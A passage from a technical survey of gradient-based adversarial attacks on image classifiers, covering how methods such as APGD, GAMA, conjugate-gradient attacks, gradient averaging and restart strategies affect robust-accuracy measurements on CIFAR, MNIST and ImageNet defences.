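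MALT is fast because it leaves out FAB and Square Attack, which account for 7,727 of AutoAttack's passes, not because of its ranking. Targeted APGD with the usual choice of classes takes 1,800 passes, 100 fewer than MALT, and is nearly as strong. On two CIFAR-100 networks that Melamed and colleagues attacked, other researchers measured 38.81% and 42.70% with targeted APGD alone, while MALT gave 38.79% and 42.66%. The random starts could easily explain these gaps of two and four images.

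A better ranking could still save computation by letting a tester attack fewer classes. Successful attacks came from the first class on the list much more often with MALT's ranking than with a ranking by logits. Attacking three or four classes instead of nine might therefore lose few successes, but all the published results use nine.

### Steering the first steps

Targeted attacks need a run for each class because the first few steps of an untargeted run often commit it to one class. If those steps were better, a single run might do the work of several. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, proposed the guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) for this purpose. It maximises

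$$L = -p_y(x') + \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The first two terms are a margin loss on probabilities instead of logits. The last term rewards any departure from the original prediction. Its weight $\lambda$ shrinks steadily to zero during the run, so that by the end the attack maximises only the margin.

The gradient of the last term is

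$$2\lambda \sum_j \big(p_j(x') - p_j(x)\big)\,\nabla_x p_j(x').$$

Each class counts in proportion to how much its probability has already changed. For example, suppose the first class is the true one, and the probabilities are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) on the original image and (0.54, 0.26, 0.20) at the current point. The second class has lost 0.04 and the third has gained 0.10. With $\lambda = 25$, the full gradient gives the three classes weights of −4, −1 and +5, so the attack raises the third class's probability. A plain margin loss would instead raise the second's, because the second class is still the strongest rival. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the attack goes back to raising the strongest rival, which by then may be the third class.

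GAMA also starts at a random corner of the allowed region, with every pixel changed by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.

The table compares attacks on four CIFAR-10 defences, with 100 steps per run. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The AutoAttack figures are from Croce and Hein.

| Defence | APGD with DLR, 5 random starts | GAMA, 1 run | MultiTargeted, 5 classes | GAMA, 5 classes | AutoAttack |
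|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled-data network | 60.64% | 59.81% | 59.86% | 59.56% | 59.53% |
| Pre-trained network | 56.96% | 55.24% | 55.06% | 54.92% | 54.92% |
| TRADES | 54.04% | 53.29% | 53.32% | 53.09% | 53.08% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 46.64% | 43.85% | 43.65% | 43.33% | 43.21% |

Sriramanan and colleagues tested ten defences. On every one, a single GAMA run broke more images than five runs of APGD with the DLR loss, and it came within 0.4 points of MultiTargeted, which used five times as many gradients. Four more random starts still helped GAMA, but they lowered the defences' accuracy by only 0.12 to 0.35 points.

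When Sriramanan and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time, they found that the extra term, the corner starts and the use of probabilities in the margin each made it stronger. However, a margin computed from probabilities, like cross-entropy, loses its gradient on a network with very large logits, so GAMA would need rescaled logits there.

### Changing the loss after the start

An even smaller change to the start of a run can have a large effect. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) combines two losses in one APGD run. APGD computes a gradient at the starting point before its main loop. The paper's simplest hybrid uses cross-entropy for that gradient and the DLR loss for everything afterwards.

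A stronger version adds a few steps at the start of the main loop. It takes the class in tenth place and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for that class:

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

This weakens the true class, although it looks as if it would help it. While the prediction is correct, $z_{\pi_1}$ equals $z_y$, and the tenth class lies below the third and fourth. Lowering $z_y$ then shrinks the denominator by a larger proportion than the numerator, so the fraction grows. The fraction also grows when the third and fourth classes rise, so these steps bring up rivals that the ordinary DLR loss would do little to raise. The attack returns to the ordinary loss once the tenth-placed classes stop changing much from step to step.

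The table gives results for a WRN-28-10 network trained on CIFAR-10. Each attack makes one run of 100 steps, except the targeted attack, which makes one such run for each wrong class.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 |
| APGD with DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Hybrid, cross-entropy then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| Hybrid with extra steps | 67.44% | 275 |
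| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The stronger hybrid closed 84% of the gap between the standard untargeted attack and the targeted one, in a seventh of the targeted attack's time. On 10 of the other 11 networks, it came within 0.2 points of targeted APGD. On the remaining network, which recognises house numbers, it was 0.7 points behind. Using the losses in reverse order gave 69.55% on the CIFAR-10 network, worse than DLR alone.

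Surprisingly, changing one gradient in a hundred lowers accuracy by more than half a point. This may be because APGD's first step has size $2\epsilon$, which sends every pixel to the edge of its range, so the first gradient alone determines where the run is after that step.

There may also be a side effect if the program keeps the initial cross-entropy as its best loss. APGD stores the point with the best loss so far and returns to it whenever it shortens its steps. Cross-entropy is always positive, while the DLR loss stays at or below zero until the image is misclassified, so no later point could exceed the initial value before the attack succeeds. The attack would then return to its starting point each time it shortened its steps, which amounts to several restarts within one run. Recomputing the initial loss with DLR would test this.

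A run can also become more varied after its opening steps. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) measured variety by how much the strongest wrong class changes during an attack, and found more of it when the attack moved further between successive points. On what appears to be the same WRN-28-10 network, the paper's attack left accuracy at 67.80% with the DLR loss, compared with 68.30% for APGD. The attack combines each gradient with its earlier search direction, so it already uses a simple form of memory.

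### What is left for memory to add

On some networks, memory can hardly lower the measured accuracy any further. The clearest case is the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, where tuned ODI gave an accuracy of 44.00%, the combined MultiTargeted attack 44.03% and AutoAttack 44.04%. These attacks choose their starts and losses in different ways, and AutoAttack includes a part that uses no gradients, so they probably don't all miss the same large group of images. An attack with memory could still find the same adversarial examples sooner.

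It could also save computation on the images that survive, which varied starts do not. Tuned ODI makes all its runs on each of the roughly 4,400 surviving images, using 3,000 gradients per image, or about 13 million in total.

Results from earlier runs might also help a tester decide which class to attack again. Suppose one targeted run at each of nine wrong classes has failed, and the tester has time for ten more. Only one class is reachable, and each further run aimed at it succeeds 10% of the time. Spreading the ten runs over all nine classes succeeds about 11% of the time. Aiming all ten at the reachable class succeeds 65% of the time, but aiming them all at any other class always fails. Concentrating the runs on one class is therefore better only if the tester can use the failed runs to pick the reachable class more than about one time in six, compared with one time in nine for a random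 guess.

A tester can also choose target classes without a record of failed runs, by using MALT's ranking, which is based on gradients at the unaltered image. Computing those gradients for 100 classes takes no more than about half the compute of one 100-step run. A record of failed runs is useful for choosing classes only if it predicts success better than the gradients do.

Remembering earlier runs can help more on networks like the MNIST one, where aiming at different classes gains little. The tuned ODI attack still needed up to 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps per image to reach 88.13% on that network. If runs aimed at the right class keep stalling at poor local maxima, knowing where they stalled would help a tester more than knowing which class they were aimed at.

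## Memory within a single run

An attack can sometimes continue a stalled run instead of abandoning it. PGD chooses each step using only the gradient at the current point, but an attack can also store the run's earlier moves, gradients and losses and use them to choose the next step. This adds little computation, because combining stored numbers takes far less time than computing a gradient. However, the steps of one long run must be done in order, while a tester can do several short runs at the same time.

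### Momentum

The simplest record is a running total of past gradients, known as momentum:

$$v^{k} = \mu v^{k-1} + g^{k}, \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(v^{k})\big).$$

Here $g^k$ is the gradient at step $k$, usually rescaled to a fixed length, and $\mu$ is a number between 0 and 1. A gradient from $j$ steps ago has $\mu^j$ times the weight of the newest one. Gradients that point the same way add up, while gradients that keep reversing cancel out, so the run can cross small dips in the loss and noise affects it less.

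A large $\mu$ also makes the run slow to change direction. Suppose ten gradients in a row push a pixel up with strength 1, and every later gradient pushes it down with strength 1. The pixel reverses direction at the first opposing gradient with $\mu = 0.5$, at the fifth with $\mu = 0.9$, and at the eleventh with $\mu = 1$.

APGD uses a milder version, which mixes in the previous move instead of past gradients:

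$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^k)\big), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big).$$

Plain PGD would move to the point $z^{k+1}$. APGD goes three quarters of the way to that point and adds a quarter of its last move. In the two-pixel example from the beginning, the second pixel swung between 0.27 and 0.21, on either side of its best value of 0.23. With this momentum, it would eventually swing between about 0.238 and 0.202. This is closer to the best value on average, but the pixel still never settles because the step size is fixed.

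### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

APGD keeps two more records, the best point so far and how often the loss has risen. At certain steps, called checkpoints, it uses them to decide whether to halve the step size:

```
alpha = 2 * epsilon
for k = 1 to N:
    take one step with momentum
    if the loss is the highest so far:  best = current point
    if k is a checkpoint and condition 1 or condition 2 holds:
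        alpha = alpha / 2
        current point = best
```

The conditions are:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the $N$ total steps. Each later gap is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For a run of 100 steps, this gives checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

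Suppose such a run has $\epsilon = 8/255$ and reaches step 41 with its initial step size of 16/255. It has taken 19 steps since the last checkpoint, and 75% of 19 is 14.25, so APGD keeps the step size only if at least 15 of those steps raised the loss. Only 12 did, so APGD halves the step size to 8/255. The current loss is 0.58, but the run had reached 0.64 at step 35, so it resumes from that earlier point.

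The second condition is meant for runs that cycle. If the loss repeatedly makes four small rises and then one large fall, it rises in about 80% of steps, which is enough to pass the first test, but the best loss never improves.

The first steps are long enough to cross the whole allowed region, so the run begins by exploring. As the steps shrink, it refines the best point it has found. Croce and Hein made the exploring phase long because random restarts had shown how much an attack gains from searching the whole region. The phase also grows with the step budget, since the first checkpoint comes at step 22 of a 100-step run and step 220 of a 1,000-step run. The loss therefore rises more slowly at first with a larger budget but ends higher, so a 1,000-step run stopped after 100 steps generally gives a worse result than a run planned for 100 steps.

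In their main comparison, Croce and Hein ran APGD once and PGD in six versions, using three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. The PGD version with momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$ did best most often. The table gives average robust accuracy over 43 defended networks.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, steps of $\epsilon/4$ | APGD | Networks on which APGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
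| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 |

The last column is a demanding test, because trying all six versions takes six times as much computation. APGD lost mainly on networks that mask their gradients, where PGD did best with a fixed step of $2\epsilon$. Large jumps probably act as a crude random search on these networks, and APGD stops making them when it halves its step size.

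### Conjugate gradients

Conjugate-gradient methods, which come from numerical optimisation, choose each new direction using the previous one, so that a step does not undo the progress of earlier steps. On a strictly convex quadratic function of $n$ variables, they find the minimum in at most $n$ steps if each step ends exactly at the lowest point along its direction.

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, turned this idea into an attack called Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG). It keeps APGD's checkpoints and its return to the best point, but replaces momentum with a search direction $s^k$:

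$$d^{k} = g^{k-1} - g^{k}, \qquad \beta^k = \frac{-\,g^k \cdot d^{k}}{s^{k-1} \cdot d^{k}}, \qquad s^k = g^k + \beta^k s^{k-1}, \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(s^k)\big).$$

The guarantee for quadratic functions does not apply here. A network's loss isn't quadratic, the attack uses only the signs of $s^k$, and it does not search for the right step length because that would take extra passes through the network.

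Suppose the first gradient and search direction are both $(1, 3)$, and the second gradient is $(2, -1)$. The difference $d$ is $(-1, 4)$, which gives $\beta = 6/11 \approx 0.55$ and a new direction of about $(2.55, 0.64)$. The second pixel moves up, although following the current gradient alone would move it down. With APGD's momentum, it would have moved down by half a step. That momentum can shorten the move given by the current gradient but cannot reverse it, as long as the step size stays the same and the pixel is away from its limits.

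Yamamura and colleagues wanted to know whether ACG really searches more widely, so they defined a Diversity Index. It takes the ten most recent points of a run and links any two that lie within a distance $\theta$ of each other. The clustering coefficient $C(\theta)$ then measures how often two neighbours of a point are also neighbours of each other. If $M$ is the largest distance possible in the allowed region, the index is

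$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{1}{M}\int_0^M \big(1 - C(\theta)\big)\,d\theta.$$

The measure is low when the points form tight clusters and higher when they are spread across the region. In the plotted runs, ACG scored higher than APGD, especially while the steps were large. The projection also undid more of each APGD move. APGD kept moving towards a point outside the allowed region, and the projection kept returning it to nearly the same place.

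Yamamura and colleagues attacked 64 defended networks with the margin loss. With five runs of 100 steps each, ACG broke more images than APGD on 63 of the networks. A single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three quarters of them. A step took about the same time in both attacks.

They then replaced the five ACG runs with one 500-step run, started from the centre of the allowed region and with no randomness. The table gives robust accuracy on five of the networks.

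| Network | APGD, 5 runs of 100 steps | ACG, 5 runs of 100 steps | ACG, 1 run of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unlabelled-data network | 60.41% | 59.97% | 60.02% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained network | 56.18% | 55.64% | 55.63% |
| CIFAR-10, margin-maximising training | 50.33% | 44.23% | 44.68% |
| CIFAR-100, the one network where APGD did better | 31.26% | 31.48% | 31.41% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 41.04% | 40.08% | 40.18% |

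Of the 42 CIFAR-10 networks, the long run did better on 20, the five short runs did better on 20, and they tied on two. The short runs did slightly better on most of the CIFAR-100 networks and on all five ImageNet networks. No difference exceeded half a point. Yamamura and colleagues conclude that ACG's variety comes from its search directions, not its random starts. The test does not show that memory saves computation, since both versions used up to 500 gradients per image. It also did not include a 500-step run of APGD, so the longer exploring phase might explain part of the result.

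On the network with margin-maximising training, nearly all of the benefit of conjugate directions came from the exploring phase, before the first halving of the step size. When Yamamura and colleagues used conjugate directions only until that halving, and ordinary gradients after it, robust accuracy was 44.23%, the same as with conjugate directions throughout. When they started with ordinary gradients and switched to conjugate directions at the first halving, it was 49.15%.

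That network is an outlier, though, and the gain was about a point or less on the others. The gain almost disappears when ACG is combined with other attacks. Replacing the first part of AutoAttack with ACG changed the overall result by at most 0.04 points on seven of eight networks.

### Averaging past gradients

Some networks have a loss so jagged that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to the surrounding area. An attack can smooth this out by averaging the gradients at many random points nearby, but each gradient takes as much computation as a normal step. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested this on MNIST in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* and found that the success rate kept rising up to about 500 gradients per step.

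Their method, Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradient Descent (DSNGD), computes only one new gradient per step and averages it with those from earlier steps. At step $i$, it adds random noise $\xi^i$ to the current point and computes the gradient at the resulting point $\hat{x}^i = x^i + \xi^i$. The direction at step $t$ is

$$\bar{g}^{\,t} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i \,\nabla_x L(\hat{x}^i, y), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|x^t - \hat{x}^i\|_\infty \le \sigma \\ e^{-10\,\|x^t - \hat{x}^i\|_\infty} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

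The parameter $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. It starts at $\epsilon$, and the attack adjusts it during the run using the gradient of the loss with respect to $\sigma$.

DSNGD weights past gradients by how close they were computed to the current point, rather than by age as momentum does. A gradient from 300 steps ago therefore counts fully if the run has returned to the same area. Schwinn and colleagues introduced the weights because plain averaging gave weak attacks. The weights make much less difference on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Two points in the allowed region can differ by at most $2\epsilon$ in any pixel, and the weight at that distance is 0.002 on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$, compared with 0.53 on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$.

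Schwinn and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 gradients per image. They used five DSNGD runs of 400 steps, so this memory supplemented restarts rather than replacing them. Their comparison also includes Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would take the run next. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Network | PGD | PGD with Nesterov momentum | PGD with DSNGD |
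|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 92.4% | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 59.3% | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 48.4% | 49.6% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, single-step adversarial training | 43.4% | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, restricted hidden space | 27.1% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

DSNGD helped most on the last two defences, whose networks showed signs of misleading gradients. The restricted-hidden-space defence changes how a network arranges its internal features, and stronger attacks had already broken it. Results for single-step training varied widely between the five networks that Schwinn and colleagues trained. On one with a spiky loss, DSNGD succeeded on 21.4 percentage points more of the images than PGD. It gained only 0.2 points on a smoother network with ordinary adversarial training. On that network, $\sigma$ shrank towards zero because nearby gradients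 all pointed the same way and the noise added no information.

DSNGD also worked well with ODI, which chooses more varied starting points. On CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary adversarial training, ODI alone lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, DSNGD alone by 1.4 points, and the two together by 3.6 points.

Schwinn and colleagues report that their attacks are 35% faster on average, meaning that DSNGD reached PGD's success rate in 74% of the time PGD took. They tested only small images. On a typical ImageNet network, storing the gradients of a 400-step run would take about 240 megabytes per image.

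### Random steps without memory

A run can also become more varied without keeping any record. WITCHcraft, an attack by Chiang and colleagues, draws a separate random step size for each pixel at every step, uniformly between 0 and $2a$. The average is $a$, the same as in PGD with fixed steps of $a$. The randomness makes the run unlikely to repeat a cycle exactly. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel could move up to 0.12 in the direction of the gradient, so it would sometimes land very close to 0.23.

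On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of WITCHcraft lowered accuracy to 45.92%, about one percentage point lower than 20 steps of PGD did. With 100 steps, WITCHcraft lowered it to 45.20%, essentially matching ten 20-step PGD runs with half the gradients. But its random steps fooled the network on only nine more images out of 10,000 than a single 100-step PGD run did. Chiang and colleagues also plotted averages over several trials, in which the gap between WITCHcraft and PGD widened as the runs got longer. That is hard to reconcile with the small gap at 100 steps, unless the plots used different step sizes.

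The evidence is more consistent on MNIST, where WITCHcraft gained 0.84 points with 100 steps and 0.91 with 500. When Chiang and colleagues varied the step size in 40-step MNIST attacks, every setting of WITCHcraft beat every setting of PGD.

### Leaving the allowed region

Once a pixel reaches its limit, it can only stay there or move back, so a run with many pixels at their limits has little freedom left. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Constraint Relaxation attack, which gives such a run more room by letting it temporarily leave the allowed region.

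The attack first runs ordinary PGD and picks the most probable wrong classes at the final point. It then targets each of these classes in turn for up to 150 steps, divided into five periods of 30. The step size $\alpha$ is $\epsilon/2$ in the first period and halves at the start of each later one. The limit on each pixel's change varies within a period, as the table shows for $\epsilon = 8/255$.

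| Steps of the period | Limit | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | $\epsilon + \alpha$ | 12/255 | 10/255 |
| 11 to 20 | $\epsilon$ | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 21 | $\epsilon - \alpha$ | 4/255 | 6/255 |
| 22 to 30 | $\epsilon$ | 8/255 | 8/255 |

The tighter limit at step 21 works as a partial restart because it pulls pixels away from the edge but keeps most of the run's progress. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the true limit and tests that copy, so only valid adversarial examples count as successes.

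Pan and colleagues tested 105 networks from RobustBench. Their attack reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of them, and on average it used 15.9 times fewer backward passes. On the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy to 73.59% with 65 backward passes per image, while AutoAttack reached 73.71% with 1,431.

The attack needs less computation than AutoAttack mainly because it targets few classes and leaves out FAB, which accounts for nearly half of AutoAttack's backward passes. Letting the attack leave the allowed region contributes less. When Pan and colleagues switched off this relaxation on six of the networks and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 points, which left it within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's figure.

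After the first of its five restarts, it also drops difficult images, retrying only those whose remaining margin is below 0.05. The published algorithm computes at least 150 gradients for every image that survives the attack, which would average at least 110 per image on the top-ranked network. The reported average is 65, so the experiments probably cut many runs short. Dropping images can lose successes, but few seem to have been lost here. Pan and colleagues examined two networks closely. Of the images that AutoAttack broke, their attack missed none on the first network and five on the second.

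It also broke 18 and 15 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on the 18 images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on ten of them every time. More random starts would therefore have been a poor way to find these adversarial examples. The relaxation may explain why their attack found them, but they did not report whether it still broke these images without relaxation. When they added relaxation to the APGD part of AutoAttack, accuracy fell by only 0.03 and 0.05 points.

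### Reusing the network's own calculations

Spiking-PGD, from *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (ICLR 2026), reuses the outputs of the network's layers from earlier steps, rather than search directions or best points. These outputs change little from one step to the next once a run settles down.

Let $a_t$ be the input that a layer receives at step $t$. The attack computes the layer's output again only if

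$$\frac{\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|}{\|a_t\|} \ge \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. Otherwise, it uses the output from the previous step.

The software treats a stored output as a constant, so the gradient passing back through that layer would be zero. Spiking-PGD therefore calculates the layer's contribution to the gradient separately, as if it had just computed the output. Without this correction, the attack was much weaker at small budgets.

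The experiments compared Spiking-PGD with three older attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. One of the three used momentum, but none was APGD. The older attacks could reduce computation only by taking fewer steps. At every budget up to the computation needed for 20 full steps, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy the most, and its lead was largest at small budgets.

The paper measures compute as the share of full layer computations that the attack carries out, not as time. The backward pass must still go through every layer, including those with stored outputs. If the forward and backward passes take equally long, skipping the forward pass entirely would save only half the time. Adversarial training with "only 30% of the original budget" therefore doesn't mean that training takes 30% as long.

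The rule can also leave an attack following an outdated gradient. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the first step changed the input to the first layer by about 1.2%, and later steps changed it by less than 1%. If the threshold is higher than these changes, the rule as published never recomputes the first layer, so every later layer receives the same input as before and the attack keeps stepping in its original direction. The adversarial training experiments started with a threshold of 10%. Robust accuracy fell sharply between epochs 25 and 50, and recovered as the threshold shrank.

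### When the record points the wrong way

Any method that uses its own history can reinforce an early mistake. The one-input network with a V-shaped loss, where adversarial examples exist only below $\delta = -0.9$, is a simple example. A run that starts at 0.5 moves up to the limit of 1 and stays there, because every gradient it computes points the same way. Momentum adds to the movement in that direction, conjugate gradients rely on changes in the gradient, which don't occur here, and random step sizes change only the length of the steps. APGD returns to its best point each time it halves its step size, and that point is 1. The run never computes a gradient on the other side of the V, so nothing in its history can lead it there, but a new random start might land there.

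In practice, attack runs also tend to keep targeting the class they started with. Yamamura and colleagues tracked which incorrect class had the highest logit during attacks on CIFAR-10. That class changed at least once on only 1.36% of images with APGD, compared with 42.47% with ACG. Among the images that ACG broke and APGD did not, the two attacks ended up targeting different classes 96% of the time, compared with about 6% when both succeeded or both failed. These figures don't prove that changing class caused ACG's extra successes, but they are consistent with APGD often failing because it keeps targeting an unsuitable class.

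ACG uses memory too, so memory alone can't be the cause. The difference may be that ACG can subtract its earlier direction as well as add it, because $\beta$ can be negative. Many conjugate-gradient programs replace negative values with zero. When Yamamura and colleagues made this change on three networks, ACG did slightly worse than APGD on two of them. On the third, which used margin-maximising training, ACG lost most of its advantage.

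The objection is stronger when the gradients are misleading. Nesterov momentum made PGD weaker on the restricted-hidden-space defence, and adding it to DSNGD raised the model's accuracy under attack from zero to 12.3%. Momentum could also weaken attacks on networks with imbalanced gradients, since it would keep accumulating the term that already dominates the gradient.

An attack can guard against this by keeping its position but changing its loss, as in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*. On the unlabelled-data network, a 100-step run that used cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss in turn, with fixed steps and no momentum, lowered accuracy to 59.97%. Single runs of the same length that used only the margin loss lowered it to 60.62% with APGD and 60.32% with ACG. The new loss must differ enough from the old one to change the run's direction.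 Switching from the margin loss to DLR, which has the same numerator, gained almost nothing on any of the 25 networks in the study.

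## Starting from earlier runs on the same input

After a run fails, the tester can use its results to choose where the next run starts. The new run can continue from the best point so far, start from an altered version of it, or start far from everywhere that earlier runs explored. Continuing from the best point helps if adversarial examples lie close to it, but starting far away is better if the attack can't make progress from there.

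### Continuing with a different attack

A run that starts where an earlier one ended needs a different loss, target class or step size. Otherwise it only extends the earlier run, and if that run was cycling through the same points, it will keep doing so.

AutoAttack starts each of its component attacks afresh on the images where the earlier ones failed. Mao and colleagues' composite adversarial attack instead starts each attack from the altered image that the previous one produced. In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) use a computer search to choose between these options.

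Their search builds sequences of up to four attacks. For each attack it picks a type, a loss, a limit on the change, a number of steps and a restart code. Code 0 starts the attack from the original image, code 1 from the output of the first attack in the sequence, and so on. The second attack has two possible starts, the third has three and the fourth has four, so there are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways to link four attacks.

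A memetic algorithm combines evolution with local search. This one evolves 40 sequences over 20 generations and tries small changes to the best ones, favoring low robust accuracy and a short running time. It scores each sequence on only 36 images during the evolution.

The table gives robust accuracy and running time on 500 CIFAR-10 images. AWP and MART are variants of adversarial training. The search found the "sequence without reuse" for ordinary adversarial training, and Sun and colleagues then ran it on the other defences too. It runs a 100-step attack on several target classes and then a single-step attack, both starting from the original image.

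| Defence | AutoAttack | Sequence without reuse | Sequence searched for this defence | Where its later attacks start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.8%, 91 min | 50.6%, 10 min | the same sequence | original image |
| AWP, smaller network | 59.0%, 227 min | 59.2%, 19 min | 59.0%, 19 min | previous output |
| AWP, larger network | 54.8%, 130 min | 54.8%, 23 min | 54.8%, 16 min | some of each |
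| MART | 56.6%, 124 min | 56.6%, 19 min | 56.4%, 17 min | previous output |
| TRADES | 51.6%, 123 min | 51.6%, 22 min | 51.6%, 18 min | previous output |
| Feature scattering | 37.2%, 166 min | 36.8%, 16 min | 36.6%, 17 min | some of each |
| Adversarial interpolation | 35.4%, 82 min | 35.6%, 16 min | 35.4%, 16 min | original image |
| Regularisation | 6.0%, 9 min | 3.6%, 5 min | 1.8%, 11 min | some of each |

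On seven of the eight defences, the searched sequences matched or slightly beat AutoAttack in a twelfth to a fifth of the time. Continuation explains little of this, because the sequence without reuse came within one image (0.2 points) of the searched one on every defence except the regularisation defence, where the searched sequence broke nine more images. As with MALT, most of the speedup probably comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which the search could not choose.

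No way of linking the attacks was consistently best either. The sequences also differ in their attacks, losses and numbers of steps, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. The published codes may contain errors, because the listing for the larger AWP network gives code 1 to the first attack, which has no earlier output to start from.

Sun and colleagues also repeated the search with every attack forced to continue from the previous one. On adversarial interpolation, this left accuracy at 44.0%, compared with 35.8% when the search could choose freely. This is weak evidence against always continuing, because the sequence that Mao and colleagues published also always continues, and it reached 36.4%. The forced search probably ended at a poor sequence, since it also lacked the local search.

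The running times don't include the search. Scoring 40 sequences on 36 images for 20 generations takes 28,800 single-image attacks, about 58 times as many as one test on 500 images. A tester would need to use the resulting sequence many times to make up for that computation.

### How far to move a stalled run

A new run could instead start near the old endpoint. If it starts too close, it climbs back to the same place, and if it starts too far away, it has no advantage over a random start.

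The one-input network with a V-shaped loss, where only starts below zero succeed and other runs get stuck at $\delta = 1$, shows both problems. Suppose the tester adds a random number between $-r$ and $r$ to the stuck point and clips the result to the allowed range. If $r$ is at most 1, the new run always climbs back. For larger $r$, it escapes with probability

$$\frac{r-1}{2r},$$

which is 17% for $r = 1.5$ and 25% for $r = 2$. As $r$ grows, the probability approaches 50%, which a fresh random start achieves anyway. No choice of $r$ beats forgetting the old run.

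Restarting near an earlier run's endpoint works better than a fresh start when good starting points are close to that endpoint. If a run is stuck at 0.5 and only starts between 0.6 and 0.7 succeed, a fresh start lands in that range 5% of the time, compared with 25% for a start within 0.2 of the stuck point.

Aleti, Wallace and Wagner (2019), in *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?*, studied this choice on 14,000 small artificial problems. Each solution was a string of three to nine bits with a score, and two solutions were neighbours if they differed in one bit. The scores of neighbours differed by at most one in half of the problems, and scores were random in the other half.

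The bits stand for the part of a larger problem that a restart may change. Aleti and colleagues computed the chance that a hill climb over those bits ends at the best solution the bits allow. A chance near 100% means that changing the bits rarely helps a search to escape. With three bits, the median chance was 100% for both kinds of problem. With nine bits, the median fell to 1% when scores were random. When neighbouring solutions had similar scores, the chance stayed above 90% in every problem, and only 10 of those 1,000 problems allowed any escape. Aleti and colleagues therefore recommend a completely random restart as the default.

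A network's loss also tends to change gradually from point to point, which suggests the same default for images. But an image has 3,072 pixel values, far more than nine bits. Mosbach and colleagues also found many local maxima close together on networks trained with logit pairing, so a moderate move might be enough there.

Simulated annealing repeatedly moves a point at random and sometimes accepts a lower score so that it can leave a local maximum. It accepts a move that lowers the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls during the search. For $\Delta = 0.5$, this probability is 61% at $T = 1$ and under 1% at $T = 0.1$. *SA-FGSM* (Benchaira and Cherif, 2026) uses 20 to 81 such moves to choose a starting point, then takes one gradient step of size $\epsilon$. The paper reports an 85.8% success rate on a defended CIFAR-10 network, compared with 35.0%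 for APGD.

This result is hard to believe. The published formula gives a high score to points with low cross-entropy, so the search would favour points where the network is more confident in the right answer. The version with the longest search also did worse than the one with the shortest on all four combinations of network and dataset, which suggests that the search isn't why the attack succeeds. In any case, the method doesn't use earlier failed runs.

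### Reusing solutions that already work

FAB looks for the smallest successful change, so it keeps going after a success. Within a run, it repeatedly estimates where the boundary between two classes lies and moves there, with a bias towards the original image. After each success, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there.

The first run starts from the original image $x$. Each later run starts at a random point $x^{0}$ with

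$$\|x^{0} - x\| = \tfrac{1}{2}\min(u, \epsilon),$$

where $u$ is the size of the smallest successful change so far, or infinity if there is none. Suppose $\epsilon = 8/255$ and the first run fails. The second run starts at a distance of 4/255. If it succeeds with a change of 6/255, the third starts at 3/255.

FAB reuses only this one number from earlier runs. It draws a new direction for each run, so it doesn't use information about which pixels an earlier solution changed. Shrinking the distance makes sense because any better solution must be less than $u$ from the input.

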